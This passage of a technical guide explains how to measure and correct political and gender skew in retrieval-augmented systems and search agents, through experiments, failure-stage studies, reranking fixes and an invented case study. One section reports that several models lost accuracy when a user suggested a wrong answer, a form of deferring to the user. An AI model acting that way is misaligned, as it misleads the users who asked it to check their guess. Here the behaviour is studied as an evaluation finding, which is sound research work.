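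Their experiments broadly agree with the proof. Across questions, the differences between CESS estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.27 with the directly measured effects. The correlation was not exactly zero, perhaps because moving the estimates towards the prediction and limiting them to the scale leaves them partly dependent on how the agent searched.

### Varying document choice and stopping

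The researchers measured this directly in a 4,800-run experiment. They ran two small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, on 200 medical questions each, three times under each of four conditions. The agent either chose its own documents or received random ones from the pool, and it either decided when to stop or always continued for ten rounds. Agents that decided when to stop did so after about five rounds on average.

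Here is an invented set of results for the minimum wage, with the Opened Mean for each combination:

| | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Agent chooses documents | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The effects are:

- choice: 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- stopping: 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02
- interaction: 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.08

They add up to 0.30, the difference between the normal agent (0.40) and the run where it makes neither decision (0.10). A random selection matches the pool's balance on average, so 0.10 is also an estimate of that balance.

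The interaction could arise because the agent opens side 1 documents first and often stops before it gets to side 2. Stopping early does little harm when the documents come in random order. Making the agent read for longer therefore helps more when it chooses its own documents. Fixing the length at ten rounds lowers the average by 0.10 in that case, but by only 0.02 when the documents are random.

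Xiao and colleagues report how consistently the effects recurred, but not their average size. They use the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated runs agree perfectly on how the effect differs between questions and about 0 if they agree no more than chance. It was 0.68 for choice with both models, about 0.10 for stopping, and 0.54 and 0.64 for the total effect with the two models. An evaluator can therefore learn something from three repetitions about which questions are most affected by the agent's choices, but almost nothing about which are most affected by its stopping.

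Stopping could have a real effect despite its low correlation. If it moved the result for every question by exactly 0.1, the effect would not differ between questions, and the correlation would be near zero. The average over all questions can still be precise when the results for single questions are not. Without the average effects of choice and stopping, the experiment does not show which matters more.

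The choice effect in this design includes the effect of query writing, because a different document can lead the agent to write a different query, which brings up different documents. An evaluator could separate the two by saving the queries from one run and replaying them in all four combinations. The researchers replayed queries in a related comparison, but not to measure how much the queries contribute.

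The four averages describe only the documents. If the generator's sensitivity is 0.6, the shift of 0.30 in the example moves the answer skew by 0.18.

### Following opposing evidence through a run

An evaluator can also record which stage the other side's documents reach in each run. Xiao and Yu did this with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. They compared these runs with runs on the same questions without the guess, recording whether at least one document for the right answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened one, and whether its final answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user made the wrong guess.

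| Model | Evidence in results | Evidence opened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

Models with similar losses of accuracy failed at different stages. The two GPT models often failed to retrieve the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but opened it less often. The other three models that lost accuracy mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The researchers excluded the tenth model because too many of its responses were missing.

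GPT-5.6 Luna's queries often repeated the name the user had suggested. The search tool matched keywords, so those queries favoured documents containing that name. A search engine that matches meaning might return a more balanced set for the same queries. Which pages the model opened is also an imperfect measure of what it read, because the short extracts in the search results often revealed which answer a document supported.

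Agents that opened more opposing evidence did not always become more accurate. When the researchers told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened such evidence about as often as before. The share of runs in which MiniMax opened it rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. An evaluator should check the answers as well as the documents the agent opens before concluding that a change in the search has solved the problem.

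### Why studies of failed runs disagree

Several studies in 2026 labelled the stage at which search agents went wrong, and their results look contradictory.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,243 wrong answers from eight agents on five sets of questions. They attributed 22.8% to a "search coverage gap", in which the agent never looked for evidence it needed. The largest category, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers, such as settling on one too early. Other categories included ignoring a condition in the question (19.1%) and trusting a source without checking it (16.5%).

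In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 830 questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were sufficient to answer each question. "Retrieval gaps", in which the agent retrieved none of those documents, made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the failures for five of the agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

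Zhou and colleagues looked for the earliest stage at which a run could no longer recover. "Exploration failures", in which the agent went in the wrong direction early in the search, made up about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose the right candidate appears in the search results, but the agent dismisses it and spends the rest of the run on another. Liang and colleagues would count this as poor handling of candidates, because dismissing the right one was the earliest error. Liu, Zhu and colleagues would count it as a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a document that proved the answer. Zhou and colleagues would probably count it as an exploration failure.

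Another figure from Liang and colleagues shows how much the definition of a retrieval gap matters. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of their failed runs. Counting all the other failed runs as retrieval gaps would raise the share from 22.8% to 75%. The true share would be lower than 75%, because a document can contain the answer in different words or provide the figures needed to calculate it.

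The studies also differed in which runs they counted. Liang and colleagues dropped runs without a final answer, and runs where the evidence was missing because of the search engine or unreachable pages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues included unfinished runs. Counting only finished runs lowered their share of retrieval gaps from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. In a smaller test on the open web, with 200 questions and four agents, the share was 68% to 88%. A language model judged whether the agents in that test had found enough evidence, because nobody had marked the relevant pages in advance.

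The task matters even when the definition stays the same, as the BrowseComp and GAIA figures show. A typical BrowseComp question describes a person or event through several indirect clues, so the agent has many places to start and can easily pick the wrong one. GAIA questions more often have an obvious first step, and errors tend to come later, when the agent combines what it has found.

Failures also differ between agents. Among the eight that Liang and colleagues tested, those that made more tool calls had fewer coverage gaps, with a correlation of −0.88. The share of coverage gaps was 29% to 33% for agents that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The heavier searchers failed more often by mishandling candidates or ignoring conditions in the question. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026)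 found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs on one set of questions, while MiroThinker-30B did so in one run.

A retrieval gap can come from the agent's queries or from the retriever. Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame the queries, because all six agents used the same retriever but found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the documents that were sufficient to answer the questions. Differences in queries explain why some agents did better than others, but the retriever may still have caused some of the failures they had in common. To test this, an evaluator could run the same queries through a different retriever and count how many of the missing documents appear.

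The labels are also uncertain. In Liang and colleagues' study, a language model suggested likely errors and one person then labelled each run, so the study does not measure how often two people would agree. Their best automatic method found the exact step of the error in 44.9% of runs and the right category in 54.8%. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that their best method identified the first faulty passage in 24.1% of 1,000 runs, and in 12% of the harder ones. An evaluator should not rely on a language model alone to label the stage at fault.

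### From wrong answers to skewed ones

These studies suggest where to look for the source of a skewed answer, but their percentages don't apply to skewed answers. A BrowseComp question has a known correct answer, often found in one document, whereas no single document can settle whether a higher minimum wage is good for a city.

A skew may not involve an identifiable error. An agent that opens a document from one side 60% of the time when both sides are equally relevant makes no obvious mistake in any one run. The skew appears only in the average over many runs, so labelling the earliest error in each run would miss it.

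Most of the studies label only failed runs, so they miss skewed answers that pass as correct. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,790 runs, both failed and successful, and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. A study of skew has to include every run, even those with acceptable answers.

Yu and colleagues used the closest existing label to skew, which marks reports that overlook conflicting sources or rely too heavily on one. They applied it to 10 of 100 reports from one agent and 23 of 100 from another. GPT-5 judged the reports and had also written the first agent's, so it may have been more lenient with those. The label does not record which side benefited, so it cannot give a signed score.

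A label records a judgement about which step caused an error, but doesn't measure how much that step affected the answer. Liang and colleagues tested their diagnoses by restarting failed runs at the step they blamed, with instructions for avoiding the error. This corrected 17.4% of Kimi K2.6's failed runs, compared with 9.4% when runs restarted from scratch and 5.6% when they restarted at the same step with only a general reminder. To test the suspected cause of a skew in the same way, a researcher would restart many runs at that step, change only the decision made there and measure how far the average answer moves.

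An evaluator can adapt the stage labels by counting each side separately. For every run, they record whether the search results included documents from side 1 and side 2, whether the agent opened them, and whether their claims appear in the answer. Suppose side 1 documents appear in the results in 90% of runs and are opened in 80%, while side 2 documents appear in 85% and are opened in 40%. Most of the imbalance then arises when the agent decides what to open. The cause could be the order of the results, the agent's source preferences or its earlier reading, and the evaluator can vary these one at a time.

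### What an agent needs to log

These tests require much more than a list of citations. The table shows which records each one depends on.

| Record | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every query and its full list of results, in order | Find out whether the other side's documents ever appeared |
| The text of every extract and page the agent read | Score the balance of what it read |
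| The complete state of the run before each step | Restart from that point with one decision changed |
| The chance of choosing each document and of continuing | Estimate the pool average with CESS |
| A fixed copy of the candidate pool | Compare what the agent read with what was available |

An evaluator should score the extracts in the search results as well as the pages an agent opens. In the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, extracts made up 66% to 85% of the text in the agents' context, while opened pages made up only 2% to 16%. The agents opened a median of one to three pages per question. An Opened Mean based on so few pages would leave out most of what these agents read.

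The probability of selecting each page is the hardest to obtain. Most agents choose a page by writing a command to open it, which gives no probability for the pages they passed over. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by having a separate program choose documents at random with known probabilities. In one experiment, the model also recommended whether to stop, and the program converted the recommendation into a probability of 0.75 or 0.10 before drawing at random. Random selection makes the agent auditable but also changes its behavior, so the results may not describe the original agent.

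An evaluator could estimate how likely an unmodified agent is to open each page by restarting the same step many times and counting the agent's choices. The estimates would remain uncertain for rarely opened pages. If the agent never opens a page in 50 attempts, the true chance could still be as high as about 6%. The evaluator could swap the order of the results or replace the agent's choices with random ones without knowing these probabilities, but would need control over the search tool.

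Developers may also withhold the model's reasoning. Liang and colleagues used only models whose reasoning they could read, because their annotators needed it to locate errors. A skew test depends less on the reasoning, since the queries, results and opened pages show which side's evidence the agent saw. The GPT-4o logs listed almost exactly the pages the model cited, which suggests that even these records may be incomplete for commercial agents.

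## Choosing a fix for the stage at fault and retesting

Once the tests have shown which stage shifts the answers, an evaluator can change only that stage. The table gives a first fix for each stage and the main way that fix can go wrong.

| Stage at fault | Fix to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Add relevant documents from the missing side and remove copies | The generator's own lean remains |
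| Query | Search with several neutral wordings and merge the results | The documents fit the user's question less well |
| Ranking | Remove the feature that causes the preference, or rerank towards a target balance | Weaker documents replace better ones |
| Weighting | Rotate the documents, hide source names or add missing facts about each study | The generator loses useful signs of reliability |
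| Writing | Tell the generator to keep each claim's certainty, or give it a fixed list of claims | More refusals, or false balance |
| Agent policy | Require a search for each side before the agent stops | The agent reads the other side and ignores it |

Some of these fixes help less than expected. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval could make answers less fair even after users had removed as much bias from the collection as they could. The retrieved documents made models more confident, so they answered "I do not know" less often and gave more biased answers. Goyal and colleagues found that query rewriting roughly halved the retriever preferences they measured, but part of that drop came from noisier scores.

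For the writing stage, a specific instruction is easier to check than a general request for neutrality. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists faults that can be named in an instruction and counted by a judge, such as calling one side's source a "respected analyst" and the other's a "partisan blogger", or demanding caveats only for claims that help one side.

### Giving the embedder an opposite lean

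Kim and colleagues corrected the bias in the answers by changing only the embedder. They trained it to place documents about women, or with conservative views, closer to each training question, and documents about men, or with liberal views, farther away. Training one version took less than two GPU-hours.

On the gender questions, the original embedder had a retrieval skew of −0.25, and the six systems that used it had answer skews between −0.51 and −0.66. The answers balanced when the retrieval skew was between 0.32 and 0.38, depending on the generator. If every document is about either a man or a woman, a skew of 0.32 means 66% are about women.

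Llama 405B needed that 0.32, so an embedder with 109 million parameters cancelled the skew of a generator about 3,700 times its size. Evenly split documents would not have been enough, because a line through the two reported points for this generator gives an answer skew of about −0.36 at a retrieval skew of zero. On politics, the same generator needed only 0.04, so the embedder just had to be close to neutral.

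Retrieval quality fell slightly. The relevance score fell most, from 0.526 to 0.481, for the version that balanced Llama 8B's political answers, and every version that balanced the gender answers scored at least 0.519. These scores come from seven standard search datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance, so they do not measure whether the documents on the contested questions became less relevant.

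The method fails if the generator leans strongly and hardly follows its documents. The retrieval skew that balances the answers is

E needed = −(answer skew with balanced documents) ÷ s

and it has to lie between −1 and 1. A generator with a skew of −0.5 on balanced documents and a sensitivity of 0.3 would need 1.67, which no set of documents can provide. Kim and colleagues found such a case in Qwen 2 7B, whose political answers they could not balance with any of their embedders. They suggest that a different prompt might raise a generator's sensitivity, but did not test this.

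The balancing values were also found using the test questions themselves. A developer would have to find them on separate questions, using a generator with the same sensitivity. The values seem to keep working after small changes to the collection. With Llama 405B, an embedder that balanced the answers on an evenly split collection still balanced them after the split shifted slightly.

### Choosing documents by predicted skew

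Zhao and colleagues leave the embedder alone and change which of its results reach the generator. Their method, FARO, uses the position weights from their linear model to predict the answer skew of any selection, then looks for the most relevant selection with a predicted skew within 0.1 of zero. It starts with 20 candidates per question and gives each document a score for each position:

score = relevance + c × w × a

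Here w is the weight of the position, a is 1 for a side 1 document and −1 for a side 2 document, and c is the strength of the correction. Suppose a side 2 document has a relevance of 0.80, a side 1 document has 0.78, and the position's weight is 0.4. With c at 0.05, the side 2 document's score falls to 0.78 and the side 1 document's rises to 0.80, so the side 1 document takes the position. If the gap in relevance were large enough, the side 2 document would keep it.

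For each of 81 values of c, the method finds the arrangement with the highest total score for each question separately. Of the 81 results, it keeps the most relevant one that meets the limit. The table shows the answer skew before and after with three documents per question. Relevance is 1 for the three most relevant candidates and 0 for the three least relevant.

| Generator | Politics, before → after | Relevance kept | Gender, before → after | Relevance kept |
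|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.24 → −0.06 | 1.00 | −0.76 → −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.18 → −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.47 → −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 → 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.62 → −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.47 → 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.65 → −0.08 | 0.84 |

Relevance fell more for gender because the collection had fewer biographies of women to choose from. Linear programming, a standard method, kept slightly more relevance in most settings but found no solution for Qwen's political answers with three or five documents.

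Gemma's political answers hardly changed, probably because FARO kept the most relevant documents (relevance was 1.00). The formula predicted that these documents already met the limit, but the real skew was larger than predicted. The gender results were worst with five documents, where three of the four generators ended outside the limit. Some positions had negative fitted weights in that setting, so FARO could place a man's biography in one of them to get more women in the answers.

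Calculating a selection takes less than half a second, but fitting the weights takes 7,200 to 48,600 answers from each generator (200 questions for each of 36 to 243 combinations). Zhao and colleagues also measured relevance by text similarity, not answer quality, and reported refusal rates only for the original systems. Given three documents, Gemma had refused 48.6% of the gender questions, so its improvement from −0.47 to −0.10 is hard to interpret without the later refusal rate.

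### Fixes to retrieval, to generation and to both

FARO and the retrained embedder apply the same correction to every question. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of a single correction when topics are biased in opposite directions. Each question had two correct candidates, a man and a woman, and the system could name either one, both or neither. The right answer was always "both", so accuracy is the share of answers naming both. The skew is the share of answers naming only the man minus the share naming only the woman. Across five of the topics, the skews averaged −0.0004, but their average absolute value was 0.0175.

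Their own fix is to train a separate version of the reranker for each topic. They first measure which gender the system favours on that topic. They then show the generator one retrieved document at a time, sample five replies and record which candidate each reply names. They train the reranker to rank documents higher if they lead the generator to name the disfavoured candidate, with a penalty that keeps its scores close to the original ones.

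They compared this fix with others, choosing settings for each that, where possible, lost at most half a point of accuracy on validation questions. RoMQA contains questions with many correct answers, and the task in TREC is to identify which people are relevant to a subject area on Wikipedia. Skew in the table is the average size over nine topics.

| Fix | Skew, RoMQA | Accuracy | Skew, TREC | Accuracy |
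|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Equal numbers of documents about men and women | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 0.0112 | 92.1% |
| Retriever retrained in one direction | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
| Changed word probabilities in the generator | 0.0174 | 54.9% | 0.0166 | 89.4% |
| Separate reranker for each topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

The separate rerankers reduced the skew by 51% and 40% without losing accuracy. Treating topics separately was essential, since a single reranker trained on the same examples left the RoMQA skew at 0.0175. Learning from the generator's replies also seems to help. When Park and colleagues instead retrained the retriever separately for each topic, using only the gender of the person in each document, the skew fell to 0.0118. Retrieval results also did not reliably predict the answers. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics,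 the woman's article reached the top five more often than the man's, yet the system favoured men on four topics.

The comparison included only one fix to generation, a technique from 2021, so it does not show that retrieval is always the better place to intervene. The skews also averaged under two percentage points before the fix, and some topics had few questions, such as 15 on human rights in RoMQA and one per topic in TREC. The reductions with two other generators were 31% and 33%. One training run takes about 0.44 GPU-hours, so trying all 16 combinations of settings takes about seven GPU-hours per topic. A deployed system would also have to recognize each question's topic.

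Yang and colleagues tested their balanced sets of documents and their instruction to weigh both sides equally, first separately and then together. These are the answer skews with the highest share of added one-sided documents:

| Added documents | No fix | Instruction only | Balanced documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 0.373 | 0.256 | 0.153 | 0.024 |
| Against | −0.325 | −0.291 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

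Balancing the documents accounted for most of the reduction in skew, as expected, since the researchers had created the skew by adding documents. An instruction cannot supply arguments missing from the context. If the generator had caused the skew, the instruction might have reduced it more than balancing did. The combined fix also worked with four other generators, whose skews of up to 0.495 fell to 0.063 or less. It needs no extra calls to a large model. Sorting 20 candidates by stance takes about 1.5% of the time it takes to write an answer on a GPU, and 16% on an ordinary processor.

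*Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts both stages, but uses a calculation instead of an instruction. A reranker keeps the mix of groups close to a target at every point down the list. A second component estimates the remaining skew, and a third uses this estimate to shift the generator's probabilities slightly when its top options are almost equally likely. When tested on classifying people's occupations, the method had the lowest retrieval skew and the smallest difference between groups in the output of all the methods compared, and it largely preserved performance. It needs access to the generator's probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

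Park and colleagues did not include Fair RAG in their comparison, and the two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which method is better. Fixes can also reduce accuracy more than these did. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs* that making retrieval more diverse in a clinical system reduced demographic bias but lowered accuracy.

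### Whether one lean should cancel another

A reverse-leaning embedder adds an opposing lean without removing the generator's, so the answers stay balanced only while the two cancel out. Suppose a developer balances the political answers of Llama 8B with documents that lean 0.40 to the conservative side, then upgrades to Llama 405B. According to the lines estimated from Kim and colleagues' results, the answer skew would jump from 0 to about 0.36, even with the same embedder. The developer would have replaced a liberal skew of −0.50 with a conservative one.

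A change of topic can have the same effect. When Park and colleagues trained their rerankers to correct every topic in the direction that most topics needed, the skew towards men more than doubled on two topics that needed the opposite correction, from 0.021 to 0.050 on actors and filmmakers and from 0.019 to 0.052 on the Netherlands. The average over all topics could still look better after such a change.

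Defenders of offsetting can reply that users see only the output. With a neutral embedder, Llama 8B's political answers would still score about −0.24, so a reader who wants a balanced answer would not get one. Park and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento that a system can fail a fairness standard even when each of its components meets it. Making every component neutral therefore doesn't guarantee neutral answers, so it is still necessary to measure the output.

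The reply is right about what to measure, but it doesn't account for the cited pages. With a retrieval skew of 0.40, about 70% of the one-sided documents are conservative, and a reader who opens the links will notice. The reply also assumes that someone has measured the output for the topic, prompt and generator in use. The separate rerankers show that offsetting can work under those conditions, since each one pushes against its topic's lean by a measured amount. A developer who offsets a lean should treat the correction as specific to one generator and measure it again after every upgrade. If the tests have found a removable cause, such as a preference for short articles, removing it is safer because the result doesn't depend on two errors continuing to cancel out.

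### When balancing creates false balance

Most of these fixes aim for a skew of zero, which is the wrong target when the evidence clearly favours one side. Suppose a retriever returns 50 articles on whether human activity is warming the climate, of which 46 affirm it, two deny it and two are neutral. Filling the quota of two for, two against and one neutral from these 50 would raise the share of denial from 4% to 40%. Yang and colleagues designed the quota for questions without a widely accepted answer, but a deployed system has to recognise which questions those are.

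A fix that adds a fringe view for balance has only moved the bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* classes false balance as a bias in favour of the fringe view. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), false balance often comes from a sincere wish to be impartial, and a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. Adding the fringe view with a rebuttal can therefore still mislead readers.

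FARO limits the average skew over a whole set of questions, so settled questions can also distort the answers to contested ones. If 20 of 200 questions are settled and correctly score 1, they add 0.1 to the average. To bring the average to zero, the method would have to push the other 180 to an average of about −0.11. The evaluator should remove settled questions before calculating the correction and keep them as a separate test of accuracy.

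For the contested questions, the evaluator can use the same calculation but keep the predicted skew within 0.1 of the candidate pool's balance instead of within 0.1 of zero. This avoids overrepresenting a position that few documents support, but it also carries over any lean in the pool.

### Retesting

A fix chosen on one set of questions may fit that set's peculiarities, so the retest needs new ones. The evaluator runs the old and the new system on the same new questions and takes these steps:

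1. Measure the balance of the pool, the retrieved documents and the reranked documents, then the skew of the answers.
2. Repeat the run with balanced documents, to see whether the generator's own contribution has changed.
3. Break the results down by topic and look for topics that moved away from their target.
4. Check accuracy on questions with known answers, including the settled ones.
5. Count refusals separately.
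6. Have people label a sample of answers from both systems, to correct for the judge's errors.

For a search agent, the evaluator should compare the uncorrected averages of what the two versions read, because Xiao and colleagues proved that corrected estimates would hide the difference.

Yang and colleagues checked whether refusals explained their improvement by recalculating the scores as if every refusal had been an answer in favour, then neutral, then against. Their fix reduced the skew in all eight tests, however they counted refusals. If an improvement disappears under one of these assumptions, the system may only be refusing more of the questions it used to give skewed answers to.

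Detecting a small improvement takes many questions. Yang and colleagues used 210, and their 95% intervals for the change in skew extended about 0.1 in each direction. Halving that margin would take about four times as many questions, or 840. Yang and colleagues resampled whole topics because five questions on the same topic tend to produce similar errors.

### An invented case from diagnosis to retest

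In this invented case, a newspaper's archive assistant answers questions about economic policy. The evaluator uses the balance of the relevant articles in the archive, −0.10, as the target. The assistant's answers have a skew of −0.40, so the excess is 0.30 towards side 2.

The documents the generator reads have a balance of −0.50. The evaluator swaps in documents with different leans and finds that the answers' score changes by 0.6 for each one-point change in the documents' balance, and that the answers score −0.10 when the documents are balanced. If the documents matched the archive's balance of −0.10, the answers would score 0.6 × −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.16 instead of −0.40. Unrepresentative documents therefore account for 0.24 of the 0.30 gap between the answers and the archive, and the generator accounts for the other 0.06.

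The balance is −0.14 before reranking and −0.50 after it, which suggests the reranker is at fault. On most topics, side 2's articles are shorter. When the evaluator edits articles from both sides to the same length, the reranker's lean almost disappears. The developers therefore cut all articles into passages of equal length before reranking, which removes the cause, rather than training the reranker to favour side 1. They also try an instruction to present both sides' findings with equal certainty.

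The evaluator tests each version on 1,000 new contested questions and 500 factual ones.

| Measure | Original | Equal-length passages | Passages and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of documents read | −0.50 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Answer skew | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Answer skew with balanced documents | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Refusals | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| Correct factual answers | 88% | 87% | 87% |

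The new passages halve the answer skew, and the one-point fall in accuracy could be due to chance. The instruction seems to bring the answers close to the target, but refusals have risen to 11%. Counting every refusal for one side and then for the other gives a skew between −0.23 and −0.01, a range that includes the −0.20 measured without the instruction.

The developers therefore add a sentence asking the generator to describe a disagreement instead of refusing. In another run on fresh questions, refusals return to 3% and the skew stays at −0.12. Its range is now −0.15 to −0.09, compared with −0.23 to −0.17 for the version without the instruction, so refusals no longer explain the improvement.

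The breakdown by topic supports the choice of fix. On rent control, where side 1 publishes the shorter articles, the original documents leaned 0.20 further towards side 1 than the archive did. With equal-length passages, the difference was 0.02. A reranker trained to favour side 1 would have increased the difference. When the newspaper replaces the generator six months later, the evaluator repeats the measurements before the new version goes live, because the sensitivity and the effect of the instruction may both have changed.
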